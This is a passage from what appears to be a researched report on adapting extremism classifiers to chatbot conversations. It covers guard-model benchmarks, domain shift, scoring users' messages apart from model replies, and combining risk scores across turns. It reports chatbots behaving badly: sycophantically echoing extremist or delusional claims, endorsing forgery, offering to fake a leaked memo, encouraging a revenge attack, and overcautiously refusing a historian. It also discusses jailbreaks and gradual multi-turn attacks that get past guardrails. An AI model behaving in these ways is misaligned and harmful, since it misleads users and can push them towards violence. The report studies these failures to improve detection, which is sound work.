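|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (passages from web pages) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
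| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat prompts | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

The model trained on about 5,000 chatbot prompts reached an F1 of 72.1 percent, against 28.4 percent for the one trained on Jigsaw's comments. Lin and colleagues say that their training set gave better results than even datasets ten times its size. ConvAbuse gave the best results of the older datasets, which fits the idea that text addressed to a machine is better training data than text addressed to people. But its F1 had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, so its lead over RealToxicityPrompts may be due to chance.

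Combining the older datasets did worse than using either of those two alone. Zhang and Yu found that varied training data helped with customer-service messages, but they created the variety by rewriting the same messages in different styles. Lin and colleagues pooled data from different sources, whose makers may have defined "toxic" differently.

The gap of almost 44 points is probably an overestimate of the loss caused by the way people write to chatbots, because the model trained on ToxicChat also learned its own testers' definition of toxicity, and its training prompts came from the same two weeks as its test prompts. The researchers split the data at random, so if people pasted the same jailbreak templates into Vicuna as they later did into Chatbot Arena, some templates may have landed in both the training and test sets. That would help explain how the model caught 83.5 percent of the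 jailbreaks. Even if half the gap came from definitions and repeated text, the remaining loss would be more than twice what Chen and colleagues measured when they moved a threat detector between YouTube and other platforms, though they measured accuracy and not F1.

### Adding the model's reply

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's answer helps a classifier judge the user's prompt. They expected it would, since a refusal suggests a bad request and a chatbot that misses a toxic prompt may give a toxic reply.

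| What the classifier read | F1 | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt only | 72.1% | 83.5% |
| Model's reply only | 63.3% | 54.4% |
| Both, joined together | 72.6% | 82.8% |

Adding the reply made no significant difference. The labels described the prompt, so the reply had little to add. Replies could still help in detecting radicalisation, where the question is often how the model responded to the user's framing.

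The classifier in the middle row never saw the user's words but could still judge them fairly well, apparently from the way Vicuna answered. If it learned to associate refusals with toxic users, it would also rate a historian as toxic when an overcautious model refused their question. Its ratings would also change whenever the company changed how often the model refuses, even if users behaved the same.

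### Newer moderation models

General moderation tools may not have improved much on these prompts. Choi and colleagues list an F1 of 25.4 percent for OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat, not far above the 20.6 percent of 2023. Guard models, which are built to screen conversations with chatbots, do better. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one from the games company Roblox that beat earlier guard models on ToxicChat and several other sets of prompts.

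The same work shows that such scores may not hold for other kinds of harm. The researchers built a new benchmark that includes harms rare in public datasets, such as attempts to lure users to another platform. Most existing guards scored poorly on it, some with an F1 below 30 percent. Roblox's own model had an advantage because its developers designed the benchmark. Still, the results show that a guard that performs well on general toxicity can miss other harmful conversations. This matters for detecting recruitment, which is much closer to luring someone to another platform than to swearing.

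ToxicChat is an imperfect benchmark for newer models. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits cases where a model's verdict differed from the dataset's label, and attributes many of them to a difference in objectives. If a user tries a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses, the exchange is "unsafe" when labelled by the user's intent but "safe" when labelled by the outcome. The dataset also contains many borderline sexual prompts, on which company policies differ. An extremism test would have the same conflict between intent and outcome whenever a user asked for a bomb recipe and the chatbot didn't provide one.

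Guard models can also give the right verdict for a poor reason. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to four guard models a little at a time and tracked their confidence. In one set of examples, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. Most guard models are trained to output a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", which Lek and colleagues think encourages them to rely on such shortcuts.

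Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label explains the text. The score is

*s* = log *p*(text | context, unsafe) − log *p*(text | context, safe),

and a positive *s* means that the text is more probable if one assumes it is unsafe. When the model judges a reply, the user's prompt is only context, which should make it less likely to condemn a good reply because of a bad question. Averaged over seven benchmarks that they had kept out of training, it ranked ahead of guards built on stronger base models. Its confidence was also more realistic. On average, the gap between how sure it was and how often it was right was about 9 percentage points, against about 14 for a rival called Qwen3Guard.

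None of these scores is for extremism. *IYKYK* says toxic-language detectors fail to transfer between datasets because the labels are inconsistent and the vocabulary differs. Extremist communities use a lot of coded vocabulary. Choi and colleagues give a parallel from finance, where a "haircut" is a cut in the assumed value of an asset. A general guard model may not flag a request for ways to hide haircuts, and it could just as easily miss a request that relies on a movement's private slang.

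### Three runs of the same classifier

The following protocol is a proposal based on these studies. It needs three sets of labelled chatbot conversations: one for choosing a threshold, one for retraining, and one held back for the final test. All of one user's conversations should go into the same set. The testers also need posts from the classifier's original platform that were not used to develop it, labelled by the same coders as the conversations. Without those posts, they could not tell how much of a poor result on the conversations predated the move to chatbots, which was the weakness of the first ToxicChat experiment.

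1. Run the classifier unchanged, with its old threshold, on the unseen posts and on the chatbot conversations. The difference is the total loss.
2. Choose a new threshold on the first set of conversations and score the final set again. The classifier itself stays the same.
3. Retrain the classifier on the second set and score the final set once more. A second copy, retrained on the same number of extra social-media posts, shows how much of any gain comes simply from having more data.

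Running a language-model judge on the same final set costs little and gives the classifier something to beat.

Testers can find out which changes make the classifier fail by altering one thing at a time in simulated conversations. They need real logs to measure how often those changes occur.

### What each result points to

Statisticians classify domain shift by what changes in the distribution of texts *x* and their correct labels *y*. In a *base-rate shift*, also known as label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. For example, extremists might write as they did before but make up a smaller share of users. In a *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. People might write terse instructions instead of speeches to their "brothers", but any given message would still deserve the same label.

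In a *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the text, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes, so the same words should get a different label. For instance, when a housing officer pastes a recruitment post into a chatbot for a summary, the post is only the topic of the conversation, not an attempt to recruit. A concept shift also occurs when the new coders define extremism differently from the old ones.

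A base-rate shift on its own leaves recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged. It lowers precision, because

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate. Retraining the classifier because of such a drop in precision would be treating the wrong problem.

| Result on chatbot conversations | Likely cause | How to check |
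|---|---|---|
| Recall and the false-alarm rate hold, but precision falls | Base-rate shift | Recalculate precision on the posts as if positives were equally rare there |
| AUC holds and recall falls, but a new threshold restores it | Covariate shift that lowers most scores by a similar amount | See whether harmless chatbot messages also score lower than harmless posts |
| AUC falls, and retraining restores it | A larger covariate shift, or a concept shift | Have coders relabel a sample using the original dataset's instructions |
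| AUC falls, and retraining barely helps | The message lacks the necessary evidence, or coders disagree about it | Supply the earlier turns, and compare the errors with the coders' disagreements |

The relabelling check in the third row takes little effort and is worth doing early. If the classifier's output matches labels made under the old instructions but not the new ones, it still works on chatbot text but is detecting a different category from the one now wanted. If it matches neither set, the difference in language is probably the problem. Several kinds of shift can happen together, so a partial recovery at one stage is more likely than a result that points to a single cause. ToxicChat seems to show such a mixture. The commercial tools' scores still ranked prompts somewhat usefully, but training on chatbot prompts brought a much larger gain.

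### Splitting the results

The testers should report results for each ideology separately, on both the chatbot conversations and the original posts, because an average can hide a complete failure on one group. If the classifier does badly on incels in both datasets, moving it to a chatbot didn't cause the problem. If it does badly on them only in the chatbot conversations, the likely cause is something about how incels talk to a chatbot.

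Splitting by request form works best with matched examples. A tester can write the same grievance as a statement, a question, an instruction to draft something, and a pasted post with a request to summarise it. The subject and most of the vocabulary stay the same, so a large difference in scores would come from the form. Good recall on statements but poor recall on instructions would suggest a covariate shift. Many false alarms on the pasted posts would suggest a concept shift, because the words are familiar but no longer express the user's view.

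Role-play needs its own comparison because the classifier may wrongly flag a novelist's militia captain, or it may learn to treat stories as harmless and miss a usable recruitment appeal presented as a character's speech. Lek and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying their credit-card prompt to see whether guards accounted for the card's owner being fictional. They also moved the suspicious phrase around the prompt. Testers could likewise place the user's request before or after a pasted manifesto, which should not change whether the classifier flags the prompt.

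All these splits require many positive examples. If a classifier catches 16 of 20 positives, its recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. Four ideologies, four request forms and versions with and without role-play make 32 combinations, so 200 positives in each would mean 6,400 labelled conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were positive, finding that many would take a random sample of 6.4 million. Examining one split at a time is much more practical, as is using matched examples, in which the same grievance appears in each version being compared.

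## Scoring the model's replies separately from the user's messages

The easiest way to run a social-media classifier on a chatbot log is to score all the messages as one text. That score can be badly wrong even if the classifier scores the user's messages accurately. No published study seems to have used an extremism classifier to score the two sides of a chatbot log separately. The evidence below concerns conspiracy theories, delusions and everyday advice, so applying it to extremism is an inference.

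Refuting a claim usually involves restating it, and longer refutations restate more. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) reports that several chatbots, when asked about conspiracy theories, all tended to outline the theory's core beliefs while calling it a conspiracy theory. For *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told a model how strongly a person believed in a conspiracy theory and instructed it to talk them out of it. In one version, they told it to answer the person's own reasons, which a model can hardly do without mentioning them. The conversations that do most to weaken a conspiracy belief may therefore be full of the vocabulary a classifier flags.

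### A refutation and a compliment

Two invented conversations show how scoring the user's messages and the model's replies together can fail. In the first, a pupil asks what the "great replacement" is, and the model explains at length what the theory claims and why it is false. In the second, a man writes that the new families on his street will leave only if somebody frightens them out, and that whoever does it deserves thanks. The model praises his honesty and tells him that most people are too timid to see things so clearly.

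Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the joined score is the average of the two messages' scores, weighted by length. Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but a simple average is enough to show the problem.

| Conversation | User's message | Model's reply | Joined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 20 words, scores 0.10 | 180 words, scores 0.80 | 0.73 | Flagged, wrongly |
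| Angry neighbour | 40 words, scores 0.85 | 120 words, scores 0.05 | 0.25 | Missed |

When the classifier scores the user's message and the model's reply together, the model's refutation gets the pupil flagged, and its 120 words of gentle praise hide what the neighbour wrote. Scoring the user's message alone classifies both people correctly.

Splitting the log keeps users from being blamed for the model's words, but it doesn't fix the scores for the replies. The good reply scores 0.80 and the bad one 0.05, because the classifier reacts to vocabulary and the bad reply contains no hostile words. Finding bad replies requires a way to determine whether a reply supports or opposes what the user wrote.

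### One opinion counted twice

When a chatbot agrees with its user, the user may still be the only person who holds the opinion, whereas two forum members who agree both hold it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question, so its answer is not evidence for either claim.

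Counting such a reply as evidence can greatly inflate a score. Suppose 1 percent of users hold extremist views, and a message is ten times as common among them as among everyone else. That message raises the probability that its writer holds extremist views from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If software then treats the model's echo as a second, independent sign of the same strength, the probability rises to about 50 percent. But if the model would have echoed anyone who wrote that message, the probability should stay at about 9 percent.

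Users can make this mistake too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly on the evidence she gets. In each round she tells the bot what she currently suspects, the bot presents some data, and she revises her view. She assumes that π, the parameter for how sycophantic the bot is, is zero. She therefore treats data chosen to please her as impartial, and can end up almost certain of something false. Real people don't reason this well, but the result shows that careful reasoning doesn't protect someone who is wrong about how the evidence was chosen.

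### What to record instead

A better record of an exchange has a score for the user's message, a label for what the reply does, and a note of who first made each claim. The source classifier can supply the score, if it works on chatbot text, but a person or a language-model judge has to supply the label.

A *deflect* label, separate from the broader "neutral" one, is useful for replies that change the subject or offer a helpline number without disputing anything. Deflecting may be the right response to someone in distress, but a model that always deflects never disputes the user's framing.

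Echo is the hardest label to apply because it requires separating acknowledgement of a user's concern from endorsement of an unsupported claim. *FIGS* (2026) criticises early tests of sycophancy for failing to make this distinction. For example, "It must be miserable to wait six years for a flat" only acknowledges the concern, whereas "You're right, they gave your home away" endorses the claim and so counts as an echo. The closest existing measure is probably in ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark. It has separate yes-or-no scores for whether a reply validates the user's emotions and whether it accepts the user's premise instead of challenging it (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026).

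A model should also be free to agree with true claims. SycoDrift, a test introduced in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), marks each user claim for its validity, stakes and openness, so the grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. Some replies still won't fit a single label. In *Just Asking Questions*, an old version of Grok often described a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts, but also presented the matter as two-sided. Coders could label such a reply both "challenge" and "echo".

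Suppose a man complains to a chatbot that the council let forty flats to families from elsewhere and that the newspapers are hiding it. The model confirms the number, agrees that the papers are hiding the story, and adds that their owners must be profiting. He answers that the owners are making money out of local families and should be afraid to leave their houses. The model then offers to help him write to his councillor. The record for this invented conversation might look like this:

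| Claim | Who made it first | What the other party did |
|---|---|---|
| The council let forty flats to families from elsewhere | User | Model confirmed it, correctly |
| The newspapers are hiding this | User | Model echoed it |
| The newspapers' owners are profiting | Model | User adopted it |
| The owners should be afraid to leave their houses | User | Model deflected |

When the user's messages and the model's replies are joined into one text, the user seems to have worked out a theory about newspaper owners and then threatened them. But according to the record, the model supplied the target. The last claim is still the user's own, and a reviewer should take it seriously.

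The first mention of a claim in a conversation may not show where it came from, since the man may have read about the owners elsewhere, or the model may have taken the idea from its stored memory of an earlier session. Users can also ask leading questions, so a claim the model makes in answer to "who's behind this?" should have a note that the user asked for it. Matching claims is harder than matching words, since "the owners are profiting" and "follow the money" may be the same accusation.

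The reverse also happens, when the user voices a suspicion and the model proposes what to do about it. In one example from *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a simulated user had doubts about vaccines. ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials, then said that the result read like "a real internal leak" and suggested adding a fake official denial. If the user's messages and the model's replies were joined into one text, it would be easy to attribute the idea of forging evidence to the user.

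People find it hard to agree on labels for replies. In that study, two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including pushback, redirection, escalation and sycophancy. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 graded the same replies, and each research assistant agreed more closely with it than with the other. That is encouraging for anyone planning to use a language-model judge, although the researchers think more training and fewer overlapping categories would have helped the humans.

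### Why models echo

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. It comes partly from training on people's ratings of replies, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. A model may also agree with a user because its persona's instructions call for loyalty, or because it is wrong. But sycophancy is the obvious explanation when an ordinary chatbot affirms a view and would have affirmed the opposite just as readily.

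Chatbots are often sycophantic when they give everyday advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When users described deceptive, immoral or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 percent of them on average, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Companies train their models more deliberately to oppose political violence than forgery, so a model that approves of forgery won't necessarily approve of political violence.

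*LLM Spirals of Delusion* is closer to the subject because its 14 opening prompts included conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs and weather control. The researchers ran 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's replies contained three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5's, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more than it pushed back. Newer models have since replaced both.

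How often a model echoes its users can also change even when the model appears unchanged. When researchers tested GPT-5 through its API in August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one. In October, the same test gave about the opposite ratio. A company that scored users' messages and the model's replies together over those months could have wrongly concluded that its users had become less extreme. Recording the model's version and the date beside each label makes this error easier to catch.

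The wording of a message also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that models are measurably more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. A model could therefore challenge one user and agree with another who holds the same belief, only because they phrased it differently.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Some replies validated elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations could seriously distort someone's view of reality, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of doing so. A company that used thumbs-up ratings to find good replies would therefore reward some of the most harmful replies that echo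 users' beliefs.

The evidence on whether chatbots that echo people's views change their politics is mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports the effect in its title from three experiments with 3,285 people. The topics included gun control, abortion and immigration, according to PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*. A stronger opinion on gun control is far from extremism, but the direction of the change is worrying. In another experiment, described in an abstract quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of economic and social decision. On average, the advice moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. A sycophantic reply can still contain information the user hadn't considered.

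*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Menczer, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which one language model tried to make another, playing a human persona, more extreme. Reinforcing a belief the persona already held had consistently stronger effects than promoting one it had considered unimportant. Both parties were models, so the result may not hold for people. If it does, a detector that looks only for new extremist claims in the replies will miss the more effective kind of influence.

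### Nineteen users who reported harm

The most detailed use of separate labels on real logs is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which Jared Moore and colleagues published in March 2026. It covers delusions, such as believing that a chatbot is sentient or that one has invented faster-than-light travel. Because it doesn't cover extremism, it can't show how often chatbots encourage political violence.

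The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion. The sample is therefore useful for studying severe cases but can't show how common they are. It contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, and one person supplied 31 percent of the messages.

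Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes, each of which applies either to user messages or to chatbot messages. Many come in pairs, such as one code for a user endorsing a delusion and another for a chatbot endorsing one. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

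To check Gemini's labels, people coded 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages that Gemini had marked as matches and ten at random. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of the human coders, and 0.613 among the human coders. The two figures use slightly different versions of kappa, but they suggest that Gemini agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other. Even so, among the randomly chosen messages, the human majority confirmed only 19 of Gemini's 49 matches.

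Because violence and suicide are serious, two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. More than a third of the violence flags were wrong, even though Gemini had context, written examples and a strict cutoff. A word-based classifier would probably do worse. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so we don't know how many Gemini missed.

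The best-known result is how the chatbots responded to those 82 messages, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. A chart shows that the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent. In the main text, the figure for encouraging or facilitating violence is 17 percent.

The statistical appendix makes it possible to work out where these numbers come from. For each violent message, the researchers checked whether a given kind of reply appeared at least once in the next three messages. They then adjusted the raw share slightly towards what they would expect anywhere in the logs:

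estimate = (*s* + 2*b*) / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of violent messages, *s* is how many of them had such a reply within three messages, and *b* is the expected share. For these replies *b* is close to zero. With *n* = 82, the 33.3 percent matches 28 cases of encouragement (28/84), and the 16.7 percent matches 14 cases of discouragement (14/84). Without the adjustment, 14 out of 82 is 17.1 percent. The 17 percent in the text is therefore almost certainly the discouragement figure, attached to encouragement by mistake. In a later summary, Moore and colleagues give 33.3 percent for encouraging or facilitating violence and 16.7 percent for discouraging it.

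Even the corrected figures are uncertain. The researchers reviewed the users' violent messages by hand but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies. In the validation sample, human reviewers confirmed only three of ten replies labelled as encouraging violence and three of ten labelled as discouraging it. One reply labelled as discouraging violence was a plea to put down a knife, which seemed to be about self-harm. Only two of the 19 users sent more than four violent messages, so a few conversations could account for much of the result. The study shows that chatbots sometimes encouraged violent thoughts, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure as precise as "a third of the time".

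One of the examples would be difficult for any classifier. A user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, taking revenge with her beside him. A coder could see the delay as deflection, but the reply accepts his belief and helps him imagine carrying out the attack, so "escalation" fits better.

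Anyone adapting the codebook for extremism would need to give drafted text its own label and score. The codebook excludes anything not addressed by one party to the other, such as a document the user pastes in or a poem the chatbot writes for somebody else. This avoids blaming people for text they only quote, but it would also exclude a recruitment post that the model drafts for a user, because the post is addressed to other people. A recruitment detector should find such posts.

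### Evidence about the user, the model or both

In the same 19 people's logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counts 59,822 chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion and 27,677 user messages that did. If both sides of the logs were scored together, chatbots would have written more than two-thirds of the messages counted as evidence against the users.

Mehta and colleagues also tried to measure who influenced whom. They built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from each party's earlier endorsements. The model fitted the logs significantly better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's. The user's messages had the stronger immediate effect, as one would expect if chatbots echo users. But averaged over all of a chatbot's messages, its own earlier endorsements raised the log-odds of another by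 1.09, compared with 0.24 for the user's. This matters for attribution because a chatbot's later endorsements may result mainly from its own earlier ones.

The method depends on the order of events, so it can't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's beliefs. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have affected the user's messages first and the chatbot's soon after. The statistical model also treats the automatic labels as correct, although human reviewers agreed with the label for only about two-thirds of the user messages labelled as delusional.

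A reply that echoes the user's framing is mainly evidence about the model. It shows that a particular version, with particular settings, did not challenge that framing. It shouldn't raise the user's score, because the user's own message has already been counted. In Jaswant Singh Chail's log, his message about assassinating the Queen was strong evidence of his intent. Replika's reply, "That's very wise", was strong evidence of a fault in Replika but added nothing to the evidence about Chail.

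A reply that echoes the user's views may still matter for the user's safety. If Rathje's results carry over to extremist beliefs, someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing is at greater risk than someone with the same beliefs whose chatbot objects. A company could therefore prioritise the conversation when fixing the model's behaviour, without treating the user as more suspect.

A user's response to the model's reply is new evidence about the user. Repeating a claim after the model has disputed it shows more commitment than repeating it after the model has agreed. If the model echoes the user, its replies don't test that commitment, so a log full of agreement can be weaker evidence of the user's convictions than a short argument.

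Testers can check how much an echo depends on the user by sending the same message to the same model from a fresh account, then sending the opposite claim in the same grammatical form. If the model affirms both claims, it is being sycophantic. If it affirms only the extremist claim, its instructions or training may favour that view. If it affirms the extremist claim for the original account but disputes it for the fresh one, the cause is probably the original account's stored memory, saved instructions or earlier conversation.

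Some users ask for agreement by telling the model never to argue or by choosing a loyal persona. This is weak evidence of extremism, because many people like being agreed with. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A user who rewrites a message five times until the model stops objecting to an attack on a minority gives stronger evidence, but a simple transcript may show only the last attempt. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with a new branch for each edited message or regenerated reply, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyse. A record of who said what first should keep the other branches too.

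## Following risk across a whole conversation

A company that scores the user's messages and the model's replies separately gets two lists of scores for each conversation. If it only checks each score on its own against a threshold, it can miss a user whose messages become slightly more hostile each time.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a failure in which every turn scores below the threshold when read alone, even though the conversation as a whole breaks the rules and a classifier that took earlier turns into account would flag it. They had jailbreaks and privacy leaks in mind. Most evidence on combining scores across turns comes from tasks like these, so applying it to extremism is an inference. One study provides direct evidence on how chatbots' replies to extremist users change over a conversation, but it didn't test a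 classifier.

### Maximum, average and moving window

Suppose a man sends a chatbot six messages about housing. The first asks how the waiting list works, and the last suggests that the newcomers will leave only if somebody makes them. A classifier scores the messages 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

The maximum is 0.6, which is too low to raise a flag, and the average is 0.42. A moving window that averages only the last three messages ends at 0.57, which reflects the recent change better but is still below the threshold.

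An average of message scores can't exceed the highest score, even if it gives recent messages more weight. Someone who sends 20 messages scoring 0.5 therefore gets the same average as someone who sends one such message, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*.

Averages also make late changes harder to see. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a lonely retiree became dependent on a chatbot. GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth, but averaging over ten turns partly hides this drop. Averages are still useful for comparing chatbots. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the average of the turn scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation.

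### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum adds up how far the scores exceed an allowance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits the method to Page, who published it in 1954, and lists it among the standard ways of detecting change in a stream of data. After each message, the software calculates

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*),

where *x*(*t*) is the new score, *k* is the allowance and *C* starts at zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of harmless messages doesn't build up credit against later hostile ones. With an allowance of 0.3, the man's six messages give:

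| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score minus 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The sum passes 0.7 at turn six, although no single message does. The sum is on a different scale from the scores, so it needs its own alarm level, and this example uses 0.7 only for convenience. A higher level would produce fewer false alarms but delay real ones. At 1.5, for instance, the alarm would come at turn nine if the man kept sending messages that scored 0.6.

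The next table compares the methods on four conversations. It gives the highest value that the moving window and the cumulative sum reach.

| Conversation | Maximum | Average | Three-turn window | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's six messages | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| The same six in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 24 harmless messages scoring 0.1, then the six | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
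| A historian's 20 messages about fascism, each scoring 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With an alarm level of 0.7 throughout, only the cumulative sum raises an alarm, and it does so for all four conversations. It does well on the third, where the small talk at the start lowers the average to 0.16. But because it detects scores that stay high, whether or not they are rising, it also raises an alarm for a man who is calming down, and does so at turn three, earlier than for the man who is getting angrier.

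To detect a rise, the company could set the allowance from the user's own early messages. Someone who was extreme from the start would then get a high allowance and might never trigger the alarm, so the company would need a fixed allowance as well.

Each of the historian's messages adds 0.05 to her sum, so she triggers the alarm at turn 14. Raising the allowance to 0.4 would keep her sum at zero and delay the alarm for the angry man by only one turn, assuming his next message also scored 0.6. Real scores vary more than these. If harmless messages occasionally score above the allowance, a long enough conversation will trigger the alarm, whatever level it is set at.

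Users may also become angrier over the course of ordinary conversations. Among conversations with at least twelve user turns, Zeng and colleagues found that the share of user messages containing insults or threats rose from 0.53 percent at turn two to 1.25 percent at turn twelve. They attribute the rise to growing frustration. An extremism classifier that reacts to anger could therefore give rising scores to a user having trouble with a spreadsheet. Comparing each message with harmless messages from the same point in other conversations would reduce this problem.

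Long conversations also inflate the maximum score. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for eight risky behaviours in chatbot replies, such as claiming to have emotions or promising unconditional agreement. The detector flagged 1.5 percent of replies in a sample from WildChat. If each reply independently had that chance of being flagged, a 100-reply conversation would have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one flag.

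### Tests of conversation scoring

Flags tend to cluster, however. Akpinar and colleagues also ran their detector on 705 conversations from people whose chats involved delusions. After a reply that showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same one, excluding one behaviour that was too rare to measure. They argue that this supports combining signals across turns. But the ratios would also be high if some conversations were full of these behaviours from beginning to end, with no build-up. Clustering also complicates the cumulative sum, because five flags in a row may come from a single role-play and shouldn't count as five independent warnings.

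Corll's alternative starts with the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, plus some bonuses. If we count messages scoring above 0.3 as matches and leave out the bonuses, the angry man gets 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.825, which is over the threshold. But if he sends 24 harmless messages first, his score falls to 0.645, which is below it. The historian gets 0.80 from her first message onwards. Corll designed the formula to detect attempts to override a model's rules, where most messages match nothing and score zero, so using it with a classifier that gives every message a score would take more than this simple adaptation.

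Corll tested the pattern matcher on a set of gradual attacks written in deliberately innocent language. It caught none of them, whether Corll combined its scores with the new formula or with a weighted average. Combining scores can't recover a signal that the individual scores don't contain, so neither method would help if a source classifier gave polite recruitment messages the same scores as recipes.

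A language-model judge can avoid this problem by reading the whole transcript. Mishra and colleagues compared several methods on 240 artificial conversations with eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and the other half were harmless conversations on matching topics. The maximum had an AUC of 0.55 and the moving window 0.54, both close to chance. GPT-4o-mini, reading the full transcripts, had a perfect AUC of 1.00.

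This comparison is weaker evidence against the simple methods than it seems, because the maximum and the moving window used only a measure of how far each conversation had strayed from its starting point, not a score for harmful content. The maximum also ranked conversations perfectly when users were wearing down the model's refusals but exactly backwards when they were piecing together private information about someone, a difference its overall result doesn't show.

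The judge's perfect score may be partly due to the templates used to generate the conversations. Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, also scored about 1.00 on a later version of the artificial test, but only 0.695 on attacks written by people. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, still scored 0.997 on those attacks.

Mishra and colleagues also warn about a flaw in CoSafe, an existing test set. In the version they used, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. An extremism test could easily have the same flaw if its positives were long simulated conversations and its negatives were short real ones.

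A judge that reads the full transcript and gives a single verdict, as the judges in the Elevate benchmark do, doesn't show when the risk changed. Running the judge after every turn would show this, but in a 100-turn conversation it would read 5,050 turns in total. The resulting scores shouldn't go into a cumulative sum, because each one already reflects all earlier turns. A single hostile message at turn two could raise every later score, and the sum would count it again each time.

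### Memory and separate sessions

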